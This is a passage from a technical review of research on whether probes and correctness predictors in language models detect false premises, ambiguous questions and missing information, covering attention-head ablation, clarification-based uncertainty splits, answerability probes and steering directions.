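If the grader accepts corrections, a high predicted score on a false-premise question may be accurate. On the five-point scale used by Wang and colleagues, a reply gets 1 if it ignores or reinforces the false claim, 3 if it only declines or expresses doubt, and 5 if it rejects the claim and explains why. On a matching scale for sound questions, a reply that "corrects" a sound premise gets 1.

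For small models, the rule for deciding when a high score is an error barely affects the result. In a check of 120 false-premise questions, Wagner's strict detector found that Llama never explicitly challenged the premise when simply asked to answer, so almost every high score on such a question is an error under any sensible rule. Gemini corrected most of the false premises in (QA)², so high scores there would usually be correct. Counting them all as failures would penalize a predictor for being right, and more often as models improve.

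The remedy is to split the false-premise questions by the quality of the model's reply, counting a 4 or 5 on the scale as good. A correctness predictor should score a question high if the model will correct the premise and low if the model will accept it. This comparison also tests whether training on trivia transfers to questions where the right answer is to correct the premise. A predictor may have learned how easily a model retrieves a date, which may not indicate whether the model will object to the question.

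### What happens inside the model

The mechanistic studies examine why a model doesn't use a relevant fact it has learned. Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. They gave the model a false-premise question followed by a prompt to fill in the true item "according to my knowledge", and measured how much each head affected the probability of the right answer.

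To isolate one head's effect, they ran the question normally and saved the activity of every head. They ran it again with the false item replaced by a placeholder such as "XX". They then repeated the original question with one head's activity taken from the placeholder run and all the others held at their original values. If the probability of the true item rose, that head had been lowering it.

A few attention heads, mostly in the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model, had much more influence than the rest. The two that Yuan and colleagues examined closely attended mainly to nearby words and barely connected the false item to the subject of the question. Silencing the harmful heads at the positions of the false item raised accuracy in every setting they tested.

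| Model and question set | Heads silenced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |

Silencing randomly chosen heads made no difference, with an accuracy of 46.2% on the films for the smaller model. Heads identified on the prize questions worked almost as well on the films, at about 77%. But the method silences heads at the words of the false item, so it requires knowing where the error is. That is acceptable in an experiment about causes, but the method can't detect false premises by itself.

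Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that the earlier paper had reported and found little or no benefit in newer models. On Cancer-Myth, 97% of Qwen2.5's replies got the lowest score with the heads disabled, compared with 95% with them enabled. If they used the same positions, the result is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a head's position in Llama-2 has no particular meaning in a different model. A fair replication would repeat the search for heads in each model.

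Linguists offer another explanation, called accommodation, in which listeners adjust what they take to be true to fit what a speaker presupposes. People do this more readily when the claim is plausible. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested whether language models do the same with blatantly false political claims, presupposed through seven kinds of grammatical trigger, such as verbs that imply a change of state. On this explanation, the model fails because the question takes the false claim for granted and asks about something else, and familiarity would be incidental.

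The two explanations, familiarity and accommodation, make different predictions when the wording changes but the names stay the same. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested this on Minerva-7B, an Italian model, by presenting a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the question merely presupposed them, but only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth. Familiarity doesn't explain that difference, because the names were the same. The experiment supports accommodation as an explanation of what the model writes, but it covers only one model and a small set of facts, and it includes no correctness scores.

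Davide and Collovà then took 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood although the true answer ranked high in its intermediate layers. Removing the direction associated with the false word from the hidden states restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction or the direction of an unrelated word restored none. They also trained a probe on 640 other prompts. The probe identified the truth with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction restored no correct answers either.

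That probe could read the truth from the hidden state without having found the part that controls the reply. This makes it less useful for repairing the model, but a correctness predictor only needs to read the hidden state. If the true fact can still be read there while the model repeats the false one, a predictor could in principle detect the conflict and give the question a low score. Training on ordinary trivia does little to teach the predictor this, because trivia questions rarely contain a claim that contradicts facts the model has learned.

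## Ambiguous questions and questions with missing information

Unlike a false-premise question, an ambiguous question contains no untrue claim that a model might recognise, and the model may know the right answer to every reading of it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, quote an AmbigQA question asking for the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. AmbigQA accepts both granite, which is right for the continents, and mafic rocks, which are right for the ocean floor.

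Suppose two models know both of these facts and give the following probabilities, which are invented.

| Model | Granite | Mafic rocks | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Model A divides its probability between the two readings. Its most likely answer has a probability of only 0.48, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it, although 94% of the model's sampled answers fit one reading or the other. Model B settles on the continents and easily passes the threshold. The two models have the same knowledge, so it does not explain the difference in their scores. A third model, unsure whether an obscure politician was born in 1871 or 1873, could also give 0.48 to one year and 0.46 to the other, but at most one of those answers is right.

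Another problem for a trained predictor is that its labels depend on how the researcher marks the answers. In Kadavath and colleagues' procedure, a question's label is in effect the fraction of sampled answers marked correct. If neither model ever asks what the user means, the labels for the rock question are as follows.

| What the marker accepts | Label for model A | Label for model B |
|---|---|---|
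| Granite only | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Granite or mafic rocks | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Only a request for clarification | 0 | 0 |

Under the second rule, both models nearly always succeed, and answer-confidence is far too low for model A. Under the third rule, both always fail, and answer-confidence is far too high for model B. The same question belongs in C under one rule and in U under the other.

### Uncertainty from the question and from ignorance

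Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question or the data, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. More training or access to an encyclopedia reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Model A's uncertainty about the rocks is aleatoric, while the uncertainty about the politician's birth year is epistemic.

Goloburda and colleagues point out that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits language poorly. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but asking the user which part of the crust they mean removes it. Asking a model to name a desert animal also spreads its probability over many answers, although the request is clear. They therefore separate lack of knowledge, questions with several valid answers, and unclear questions. A system should abstain or look the matter up in the first case, give any valid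 answer in the second, and ask for clarification in the third.

### Clarifying the question and measuring again

One way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to clarify the question and see how much uncertainty remains. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes generating several clarifications, adding each one to the question, and collecting the model's answer probabilities every time. The uncertainty measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability. The method splits it as follows:

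entropy of the averaged answers = average entropy after clarification + uncertainty due to the question

Suppose model A gives granite 0.94, mafic rocks 0.02 and other answers 0.04 when "on the continents" is added to the question. When "on the ocean floor" is added instead, it gives mafic rocks 0.90, granite 0.02 and other answers 0.08. The average of the two is model A's original distribution, which has an entropy of 0.88 if we count "other" as a single answer. The entropies after clarification are 0.27 and 0.38, which average 0.32. The remaining 0.56 is due to the question's ambiguity.

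The method can also detect ambiguity that model B's original answers don't reveal. Those answers have an entropy of only 0.23, but if model B knows both facts, its answers to the clarified questions should be much like model A's. This works only if the clarifications cover both readings. If they all mention the continents, the question looks clear. According to the paper, the uncertainty left after clarification matches epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and even then it departs from the traditional definition.

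*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses clarification to check a different method, which attributes a model's uncertainty to a source. On questions from AmbigQA and OpenBookQA, a set of commonsense questions, clarification greatly reduced uncertainty that the method had attributed to ambiguity and had little effect on uncertainty it had attributed to missing knowledge. This is good evidence that the two sources can be told apart in practice. Neither paper trains anything on whether the model's answers are correct.

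### How models usually behave

Whether a correctness predictor flags ambiguous questions depends a lot on whether real models behave more like A or B. Goloburda and colleagues tested this with their 539 matched question sets. They computed 16 uncertainty scores, none of them trained on correctness, for GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

On the unclear questions, the models mostly behaved like B. Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification or declined in 3.5% of cases and Qwen2.5 14B in 0.7%. The other three models, including GPT-4.1, never did. The prompt included the instruction "Provide only the answer", which discourages clarifying questions, so the rates would probably be higher in an ordinary chat. Uncertainty was lower on the unclear questions than on questions the models answered wrongly, but on questions with several valid answers it rose even when the answer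 was right. If a question has N equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/N, the uncertainty computed from that probability is ln N, so it grows with the number of valid answers the model can give.

The result for unclear questions (U) compares them with wrongly answered questions (W), but a system needs to separate them from correctly answered ones (C). Goloburda and colleagues' filtering measure, on which 0 is random and 1 is perfect, gives some evidence on this second comparison. For Gemma 3 12B, the probability of the whole answer scored 0.564 on the clear single-answer questions and 0.394 with the unclear ones added. The model had answered 167 clear questions wrongly, so the 539 unclear questions made up 76% of those that should have been rejected. If the probability had separated unclear questions from correctly answered ones no better than chance, the second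 score should have fallen to roughly 0.13. This estimate is crude because the measure doesn't average over groups as neatly as AUROC does, but it suggests that confidence still ranks many unclear questions below correctly answered ones.

Asking the model to state the probability that its answer is correct, a method similar to P(True), worked better in some models. For Gemma, the score's performance fell only from 0.437 to 0.415, and for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 14B it was the best of the 16 scores on the mixture. Averaged over all five models, its performance fell from 0.611 to 0.422, so it doesn't solve the problem in general.

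Other evidence also suggests that models tend to settle on one reading. *MAQA* (2024) tested uncertainty scores on its own dataset of questions with several right answers and on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. The AUROC for predicting correct answers fell much less on AmbigQA, which the paper attributes to most ambiguous questions still calling for a single answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that each of six uncertainty measures separated AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from its clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55 on Llama 3.1 8B. If the model had usually divided its probability between readings, the measures should have separated the questions better.

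### Predictors trained with ambiguous questions

Staliūnaitė and colleagues come closest to testing a correctness predictor on ambiguous questions. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's errors from the six uncertainty measures. A second version also used an estimate of how ambiguous the question was. In the second version, the estimate divides the work between two networks, one meant for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted reading of the question. They used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 10,036 training questions from AmbigQA.

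The table gives their results for Qwen3 14B on the same kind of filtering measure. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. The mutual-information score measures how much the model's answers change when the prompt contains earlier answers.

| Input to the error predictor | Test set | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Estimated ambiguity |
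|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six measures | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| Semantic entropy only | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| All six measures | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| Semantic entropy only | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Mutual information only | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Ambiguity information helps a weak predictor a lot and a strong one slightly. But the estimate often helps more than the labels it was trained to reproduce. In the last row, the labels changed nothing while the estimate nearly tripled the score, which is hard to explain if the gain comes from ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think a continuous estimate carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. It seems likelier to me that the estimate works partly as a second error predictor. They also chose settings on the same questions they report, which they acknowledge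 may inflate the results.

The TriviaQA labels are doubtful too. A language model assigned them, and according to the paper, about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. But the accuracies it reports for clear, ambiguous and all questions are consistent only if about 48% of the validation questions were labeled ambiguous. Even if the correct share is 16%, correctness predictors trained on TriviaQA have already seen ambiguous questions, with answers graded against whatever the trivia writers accepted.

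Their example of a repaired prediction is the question of how many levels Pac-Man has. The answer is 256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor using semantic entropy gave a 73.8% chance of error, and the version with estimated ambiguity gave 0.0%. The estimated probability of ambiguity was 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a question about how many lines a sonnet has, so the detector barely distinguished the two. The detector's AUROC on AmbigQA ranged from 0.69 to 0.73 across the five models.

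This study tested a correctness-trained predictor on ambiguous questions, but the predictor's training data also included ambiguous questions, and a lucky choice of reading counted as success. The questions therefore fell into C and W, and the experiment has no U group. It shows that ambiguity makes errors harder to predict, which agrees with a result by Tomov and colleagues, cited by Staliūnaitė and colleagues. Tomov's group proved that scores based on agreement between sampled answers are guaranteed to track the model's ignorance only when the question itself adds no uncertainty. None of these studies trained a predictor on clear questions alone and then measured how often it approved questions that need clarification.

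### Reading ambiguity from hidden states

Hidden states contain more information about ambiguity than the six uncertainty measures do. Staliūnaitė and colleagues fitted a regression to a middle-layer hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B, read at the last token of the answer, and it separated AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from its clear ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In a 2023 study, Jeremy Cole and colleagues tried to predict ambiguity from a model's outputs and never got meaningfully above chance.

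*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trains linear probes to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, using hidden states averaged over the question's tokens. The question pairs come from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, where answers depend on time or place. The paper then tests whether a few of the most heavily weighted neurons are enough to detect ambiguity, and whether changing their activity makes a model abstain where it would have answered confidently.

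These probes detect ambiguity rather than predict correctness, and they may partly respond to the extra words in a clarified question, such as a date or place. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise this concern about a study that compared original questions with clarified versions, in which the signal peaked in early layers that mostly represent wording.

Some questions can't be answered because the accompanying passage lacks the necessary information. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* estimates how much usable information a passage provides about a question at each layer of the model, and treats a low total across layers as a sign that the question is unanswerable. This total separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than any single layer did. The paper tests unclear prompts by varying the instructions around the question, so its results don't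 show how the method handles a question with two possible meanings.

### A missing quantity

When a mathematics problem is missing a quantity, the model has no familiar reading to settle on, so it has to invent something to produce a number. In the problem about Samanta, Mark and Eric, a model that assumes Eric has 8 points will reach a total of 40 with correct arithmetic. A predictor that responds to the difficulty of the arithmetic would predict a correct answer. Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained probe would be little help, because it was near chance even on school problems that have answers.

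Sun and colleagues tested 31 models on UMWP, their set of altered school problems, and checked whether the replies treated a problem as unanswerable. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 score of 85.24 out of 100, and five volunteers averaged 93.16 on a sample. Models are much worse at declining unanswerable competition mathematics problems. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five open reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025). The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

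| Model | Unanswerable SUM problems declined | Unanswerable UMWP problems declined | Answerable SUM problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9% | 30.7% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1% | 47.7% | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.0% | 49.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% | 80.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% | 82.3% | 66.6% |

The failures took two forms. In some cases the model invented the missing detail and gave a final answer. In others it reasoned in circles until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, for example on a problem that uses an operation ⊗ without defining it. Liu and colleagues call this cognitive fixation. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 27.8% of the unanswerable SUM problems led to invented answers and 55.3% to fixation. For Qwen3 8B the figures were 16.6% and 36.3%. Fixation wastes computation, but a system can detect that no answer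 has arrived, so the invented answers are the ones a correctness predictor would have to catch.

Liu and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had detected the flaw. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. This second test is weaker than it looks, because the request reveals that the problem has a flaw.

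The evidence from probes is better. A linear classifier was trained at each layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems, using activations sampled throughout the reasoning. New problems were classified by averaging the classifier's predictions over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models.

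By that stage the model may have written that the problem lacks information, and the probe could be detecting those words. Kamiński and colleagues partly address this objection by probing hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, in the 7-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues' test. Their probes separated answerable from unanswerable problems with AUROCs of 0.871 on SUM and 0.948 on UMWP. A word-count classifier scored below chance on SUM, with an AUROC of 0.24. So the model's activations contain information about the missing quantity before the model starts working on the problem, yet it declined only 21.1% of the unanswerable SUM problems.

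Liu and colleagues monitored the reasoning and inserted a warning about missing information whenever a trigger fired. One trigger was a probe that detects whether a question is answerable, rather than predicting whether the answer will be correct. With this probe, the 7-billion-parameter model declined 73.9% of the unanswerable SUM problems, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. With a trigger that required a confident "I don't know" at an intermediate point, it declined only 31.2% of the unanswerable problems.

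In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained a correctness probe for mathematics. A model paused partway through a solution and wrote a question to a teacher, which in most of the experiments was a copy of the same model. The probe used the model's hidden states before and after the question to predict how often the finished solutions would be correct. The two states together predicted this better than either one alone, even before the teacher replied. Luo and colleagues used only problems with answers. Applying the probe to the problem about Samanta would directly test whether it flags missing information, since the model could ask how many points Eric has and the probe's score should then be low.

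### Facts that arrive turn by turn

In a conversation, a question may lack information because the user hasn't finished. Kamiński and colleagues built a set of 423 conversations in which the user reveals one fact per turn, in random order. The tasks are solving school mathematics problems, writing small Python functions and writing sentences from data. One asks how much Maria raises if she bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each. The state after each user turn is labelled underspecified until the user has given every necessary fact, and answerable from then on, which gives 1,661 labelled states. About a fifth of the conversations are complete before the final turn, so a detector can't succeed just by labelling only the final turn as answerable.

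They first applied probes trained on single questions to these conversations without retraining. The probes had carried over well between the two mathematics sets. At the middle and late layers, where the probes work best on single questions, the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models, so at worst the ranking was mostly reversed. The AUROC was higher at the first one or two layers, at 0.77 to 0.85, but that signal comes partly from surface wording. In 74% to 98% of conversations, depending on the model, the probe classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too early.

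Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.925 to 0.935, but a score based only on how far through the conversation a turn came reached 0.934. Kamiński and colleagues therefore compared states at the same turn number, where the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81. A word-count classifier using only the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states contain the information, but there is no sign that the probes extract anything that isn't already available from the text.

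Some early declarations are also hard to call mistakes. In one run of the muffin conversation, the model knew by the third turn that there were 6 trays of 12 muffins and that "the muffins I do sell" cost $2 each. The probe trained on conversations gave a 0.35 probability that something was missing, and the model answered $144, which is correct for those facts. Only the words "I do sell" suggest that some muffins go elsewhere. The user then mentioned the donation, and the model changed its answer to $108. A correctness predictor that gave $144 a high score would have been right about the arithmetic, but $144 is still marked wrong because the expected answer is $108.

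## Whether ignorance and unanswerability share one internal signal

A correctness predictor trained on trivia learns how a model's hidden states differ between answerable questions it is about to get right and those it is about to get wrong. If unanswerable questions shift the hidden states in the same way that errors do, the predictor will flag them without having seen any in training. If the shift is different, how well the predictor flags them depends on how much the two shifts overlap, and a system may also need an answerability detector.

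In this literature, "signal" usually means a direction in the space of hidden states, such as the one Cencerrado and colleagues found running from wrong answers to right ones. Three theses about these directions lead to different predictions.

According to the one-signal thesis, a single direction separates questions a model can answer from those it can't. For Mistral 7B, questions about A. A. Milne's birth year and the year of Einstein's nonexistent chemistry prize would both lie at the low end. According to the two-signal thesis, one direction tracks whether the model has the answer and another tracks whether an answer exists, so the Milne question is low on the first and high on the second. According to the several-signal thesis, unanswerability also has separate directions for different types, such as false premises, missing quantities and unsettled questions.

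| Test | One signal | Two signals | Several signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on C and W, then score U | U scores as low as W | U could score anywhere | U could score anywhere |
| Train on C and U, then score W | W scores as low as U | W scores as high as C | W scores as high as C |
| Train on one kind of unanswerable question, then score another | Works | Works | Fails |

The directions for ignorance and unanswerability can also overlap partially. Most of the results show this, so the size of the overlap matters more than a yes-or-no answer.

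### What transfer, angles and interventions can show

A transfer test applies a probe trained on one pair of groups to another pair without retraining it. Suppose the scores in each group follow bell curves, and researchers first rescale the hidden states so that they have the same spread in every direction, a step called whitening. Then

transfer AUROC = Φ(c × Φ⁻¹(own AUROC))

where "own AUROC" is what a probe trained on the second pair achieves there, and c is the cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the second pair's own probe reaches 0.99, a probe at an angle of 75 degrees to it still reaches 0.73. A respectable transfer result is therefore compatible with two mostly different directions.

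Surface cues can make a transfer test misleading in either direction. A probe can transfer because both question sets share a cue, such as a philosophical tone in the unanswerable questions. It can also fail to transfer because it relied on a cue that the second set lacks, even though the hidden states share a deeper signal.

Researchers can also measure the angle between two directions, but the angle depends on the coordinates. Hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, and a small shift along a high-variance direction can dominate the difference between two group averages. Whitening removes this effect and can change the angle considerably.

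The angle also depends on the wording of the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a different concept, whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. Each direction was the difference between the average hidden states for prompts that announced an evaluation and prompts that looked like ordinary use, with identical task text in both. Two directions built from the same wording and different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Two built from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, although both were meant to capture the same concept. An angle of that size between an ignorance direction and an unanswerability direction would therefore not establish that they are two signals. It would not show that they are unrelated either, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have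 a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

In an intervention, researchers add a direction to the hidden state while the model runs, or erase it, and check whether the replies change. This can show that the model's behaviour depends on the direction, which transfer and angles can't show. But it doesn't settle what the direction represents. A direction that makes a model reply "unanswerable" might represent the lack of an answer, or only the decision to decline.

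### Wrong answers side with right ones

Wagner compares ignorance and unanswerability most directly, using the SelfAware questions. The hidden state came from the last token of the prompt. The second and third columns of the table give the AUROCs of the answerability and correctness regressions, respectively.

The last three columns describe a direction trained only on C and U, which Wagner then used to score W questions. In the final column, 0 is the average position of U and 1 is the average position of C.

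| Model | Answerable against U | C against W | Trained on C and U: W against U | Trained on C and U: C against W | Position of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

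The answerability probe is almost perfect for every model, while the correctness probe is poor for the two smallest. Answerable questions the model got wrong (W) landed most of the way towards those it got right (C), and the direction separated W from unanswerable questions (U) almost perfectly. If ignorance and unanswerability shared one signal, W should have landed near U.

But C and W share a source that U does not, so a probe that learned only to recognise trivia-style questions would also put W with C. This is a serious possibility, since word counts alone separated SelfAware's two groups with AUROCs of 0.87 in Wagner's test and 0.94 in Kamiński and colleagues' test. It also weakens the case against the one-signal thesis. When style separates C from U this well, a regression gains little from using any other difference, so the hidden states could contain a shared "cannot answer" signal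 that has little effect on the direction the regression finds.

Mathematics gives a cleaner comparison because the problems in SUM come in edited pairs, and word counts don't help tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Kamiński and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.871 on them for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which solved 69.7% of the solvable problems. If the model's hidden states were indistinguishable for the solvable problems it failed and the unsolvable ones, the AUROC between those two groups would be 0.5. Then, even if the probe perfectly separated solved problems from unsolvable ones, its overall AUROC could not exceed 0.697 + 0.303 × 0.5, or 0.85. The measured value is only slightly higher, and sampling error could account for the difference. But perfect separation is unlikely, so the hidden states probably reflect missing information and not just difficulty.

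The two signals could still overlap, and the last two columns of Wagner's table suggest they do. The direction trained on C and U was trained without any wrongly answered questions, yet it ranked C above W in all five models. For the smallest Qwen model, it did this as well as the probe trained to separate C from W. As the models get larger, W moves closer to U.

Applying the transfer formula to the two probes' C–W figures gives a rough estimate of the overlap, a cosine of 0.45 to 0.49 for the three larger models. Because the cosine is the same in both directions, the formula also predicts how the correctness probe would score the unanswerable questions, which Wagner doesn't report. The predicted C–U AUROC is 0.84 to 0.87. On this estimate, a correctness probe would flag most of SelfAware's unanswerable questions despite not being trained on any.

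The estimate is uncertain because Llama's test half contained only about 33 correctly answered questions and 42 wrongly answered ones. Sampling error in its C–W figure alone allows a C–U value from about 0.65 to 0.96. The formula also assumes that each probe found the best direction, which is unlikely with so few correct answers to train on. Style differences in SelfAware inflate the separation between C and U, so the C–U value would probably be lower on questions with matched wording.

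Wagner's country questions keep the wording fixed, but they test ignorance, since every question has an answer. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a hidden-state probe recognised obscure countries with an AUROC of 0.80 on capitals and 0.87 on official languages. If a detector trained on SelfAware gave the obscure countries low scores, it would be responding to ignorance as well as unanswerability. Wagner does not report this test.

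### Whether ignorance is itself one signal

The claim that ignorance and unanswerability share one internal signal depends on the assumption that a model's wrong answers have something in common. Two studies cast doubt on that assumption, although both used only answerable questions.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, studied sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave the models about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities for the four options. They classified the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and dropped the rest. They then looked for features that were more active in uncertain right answers, or in confident wrong answers, than in confident right answers.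 They also switched features off and measured the change in accuracy.

| Features in Llama more active in | Number | Effect of switching them off |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain right answers only | 700 | Accuracy fell, by up to 10.2 points for a single feature |
| Confident wrong answers only | 255 | Almost no change in accuracy for 68% of the features tested |
| Both | 102 | Accuracy rose 1.1 points and entropy fell 75% when 55 were off together |

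Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. Their evidence for distinct uncertainty features is good, but their evidence for separate error features is thin. Only 7.5% of the 255 error features kept their classification when the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, and most of the others joined the mixed group. The error features were also weak, with average activations on confident wrong and confident right answers less than 0.8 standard deviations apart. If the activations followed bell curves, no single feature would separate the two kinds of answer with an AUROC above about 0.71.

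This matters for false premises because a fluent answer to the question about Einstein's chemistry prize closely resembles a confident wrong answer. Three of the mixed features predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79. A predictor that relied on such features would partly measure uncertainty, so it would tend to approve a false-premise question that the model answers confidently. This is an extrapolation, but running SelfAware or CREPE through the same autoencoders would show which features unanswerable questions activate.

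In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a separate correctness probe on each of 16 question sets covering trivia, science, common sense, mathematics and programming. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for different sets were nearly at right angles to one another. Most probes predicted correctness on their own set but fell towards chance on the others. The exceptions were three sets of school mathematics problems, whose probes had much in common, and the factual sets. Similarly, Cencerrado and colleagues found that their trivia direction predicted correctness on questions about cities and birth years but not on mathematics.

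If ignorance of a date and failure at arithmetic have unrelated directions, no single direction can cover all ignorance, let alone unanswerability. But the measurements probably exaggerate the separation. Cohen and colleagues scored transfer by accuracy, so a probe that ranked well but had a badly placed threshold would appear to fail. A regression on thousands of activations also has many nearly equivalent solutions, so two probes for the same property can point in quite different directions. But the directions also differed a lot in Noël's experiment, which computed them as differences of averages, without any fitting.

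Cohen and colleagues also argue that training a model to express uncertainty helps merge these types into one, which makes correctness easier to predict. Their results are mixed. Probes on an instruction-tuned Llama beat probes on the original model on 11 of the 16 sets. But probes on a Mistral model trained with a special token for uncertainty beat probes on the ordinary version on 7 sets and did worse on 9.

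### Passages that lack the answer

The early evidence for an answerability direction came from reading comprehension. In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. They trained a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples.

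With an ordinary prompt, the models' replies identified unanswerable questions with F1 scores of 5.7 to 46.3 out of 100, because the models usually invented an answer. The probes scored 75.5 to 90.4, so the models evidently encoded information that their replies didn't reflect. Adding a sentence to the prompt that allowed the reply "unanswerable" raised the replies' scores to 54.1 to 92.3.

The probes also transferred between the three sets. Slobodkin and colleagues emphasise that the transferred scores were well above those of probes on the first layer, which has not yet combined the words into a meaning. But the first layer is a weak baseline. Most of its probes scored below 50, while labelling every question unanswerable would score about 67 on SQuAD 2.0, 82 on Natural Questions and 57 on MuSiQue, given the proportions in their test sets. The probes trained and tested on Natural Questions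 scored 85.5 to 87.3, only a little better than labelling every question unanswerable. The results for the other two sets are stronger.

They also erased the answerability direction from the 20-billion-parameter model on SQuAD 2.0, changing the hidden state as little as possible while preventing a linear classifier from detecting answerability. The F1 score of the model's own replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%. The erasure therefore did some general damage, but its effect on abstention was much larger.

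Lavi and colleagues replaced the regression with a difference of averages. For each layer and for several token positions at the end of the prompt, they computed

v = mean h(unanswerable) − mean h(answerable)

where h is the hidden state. To choose among these candidates, they added each v to the hidden state on validation questions and measured how much it made the model abstain. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer, so the measure was the average of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reply starts with "un". The candidate with the highest value became the detector, and a question's position along it is the score.

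The models were Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and the best layers were near the middle of each. The training questions came from SQuAD 2.0, REPLIQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. On the dataset it was trained on, the difference of averages had a mean F1 score of about 83, slightly below the logistic regression's 87. On unseen datasets, recall (the share of unanswerable questions caught) fell by an average of 30.2% for the regression and 7.4% for the difference of averages. A plausible reason is that the regression can fit peculiarities of its training set that a difference of averages cannot.

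Some failures came only from the threshold. In Llama, the MuSiQue direction caught 18.5% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with its original threshold and 78.1% after Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using SQuAD 2.0 examples. They also read 100 of the remaining errors and found that 26 had the wrong label.

When Lavi and colleagues steered the models by adding the direction at twice its unit length, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted the same amount, abstention fell to 19.4% on unanswerable questions and 2.0% on answerable ones. The direction therefore controls whether the model declines, but they had selected it for that effect, so the steering results are weaker evidence that it represents unanswerability itself. A model that declines when it lacks a fact might use the same direction, which would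 fit the one-signal thesis, but their datasets and tests don't separate W from C.

### From passages to philosophy and false premises

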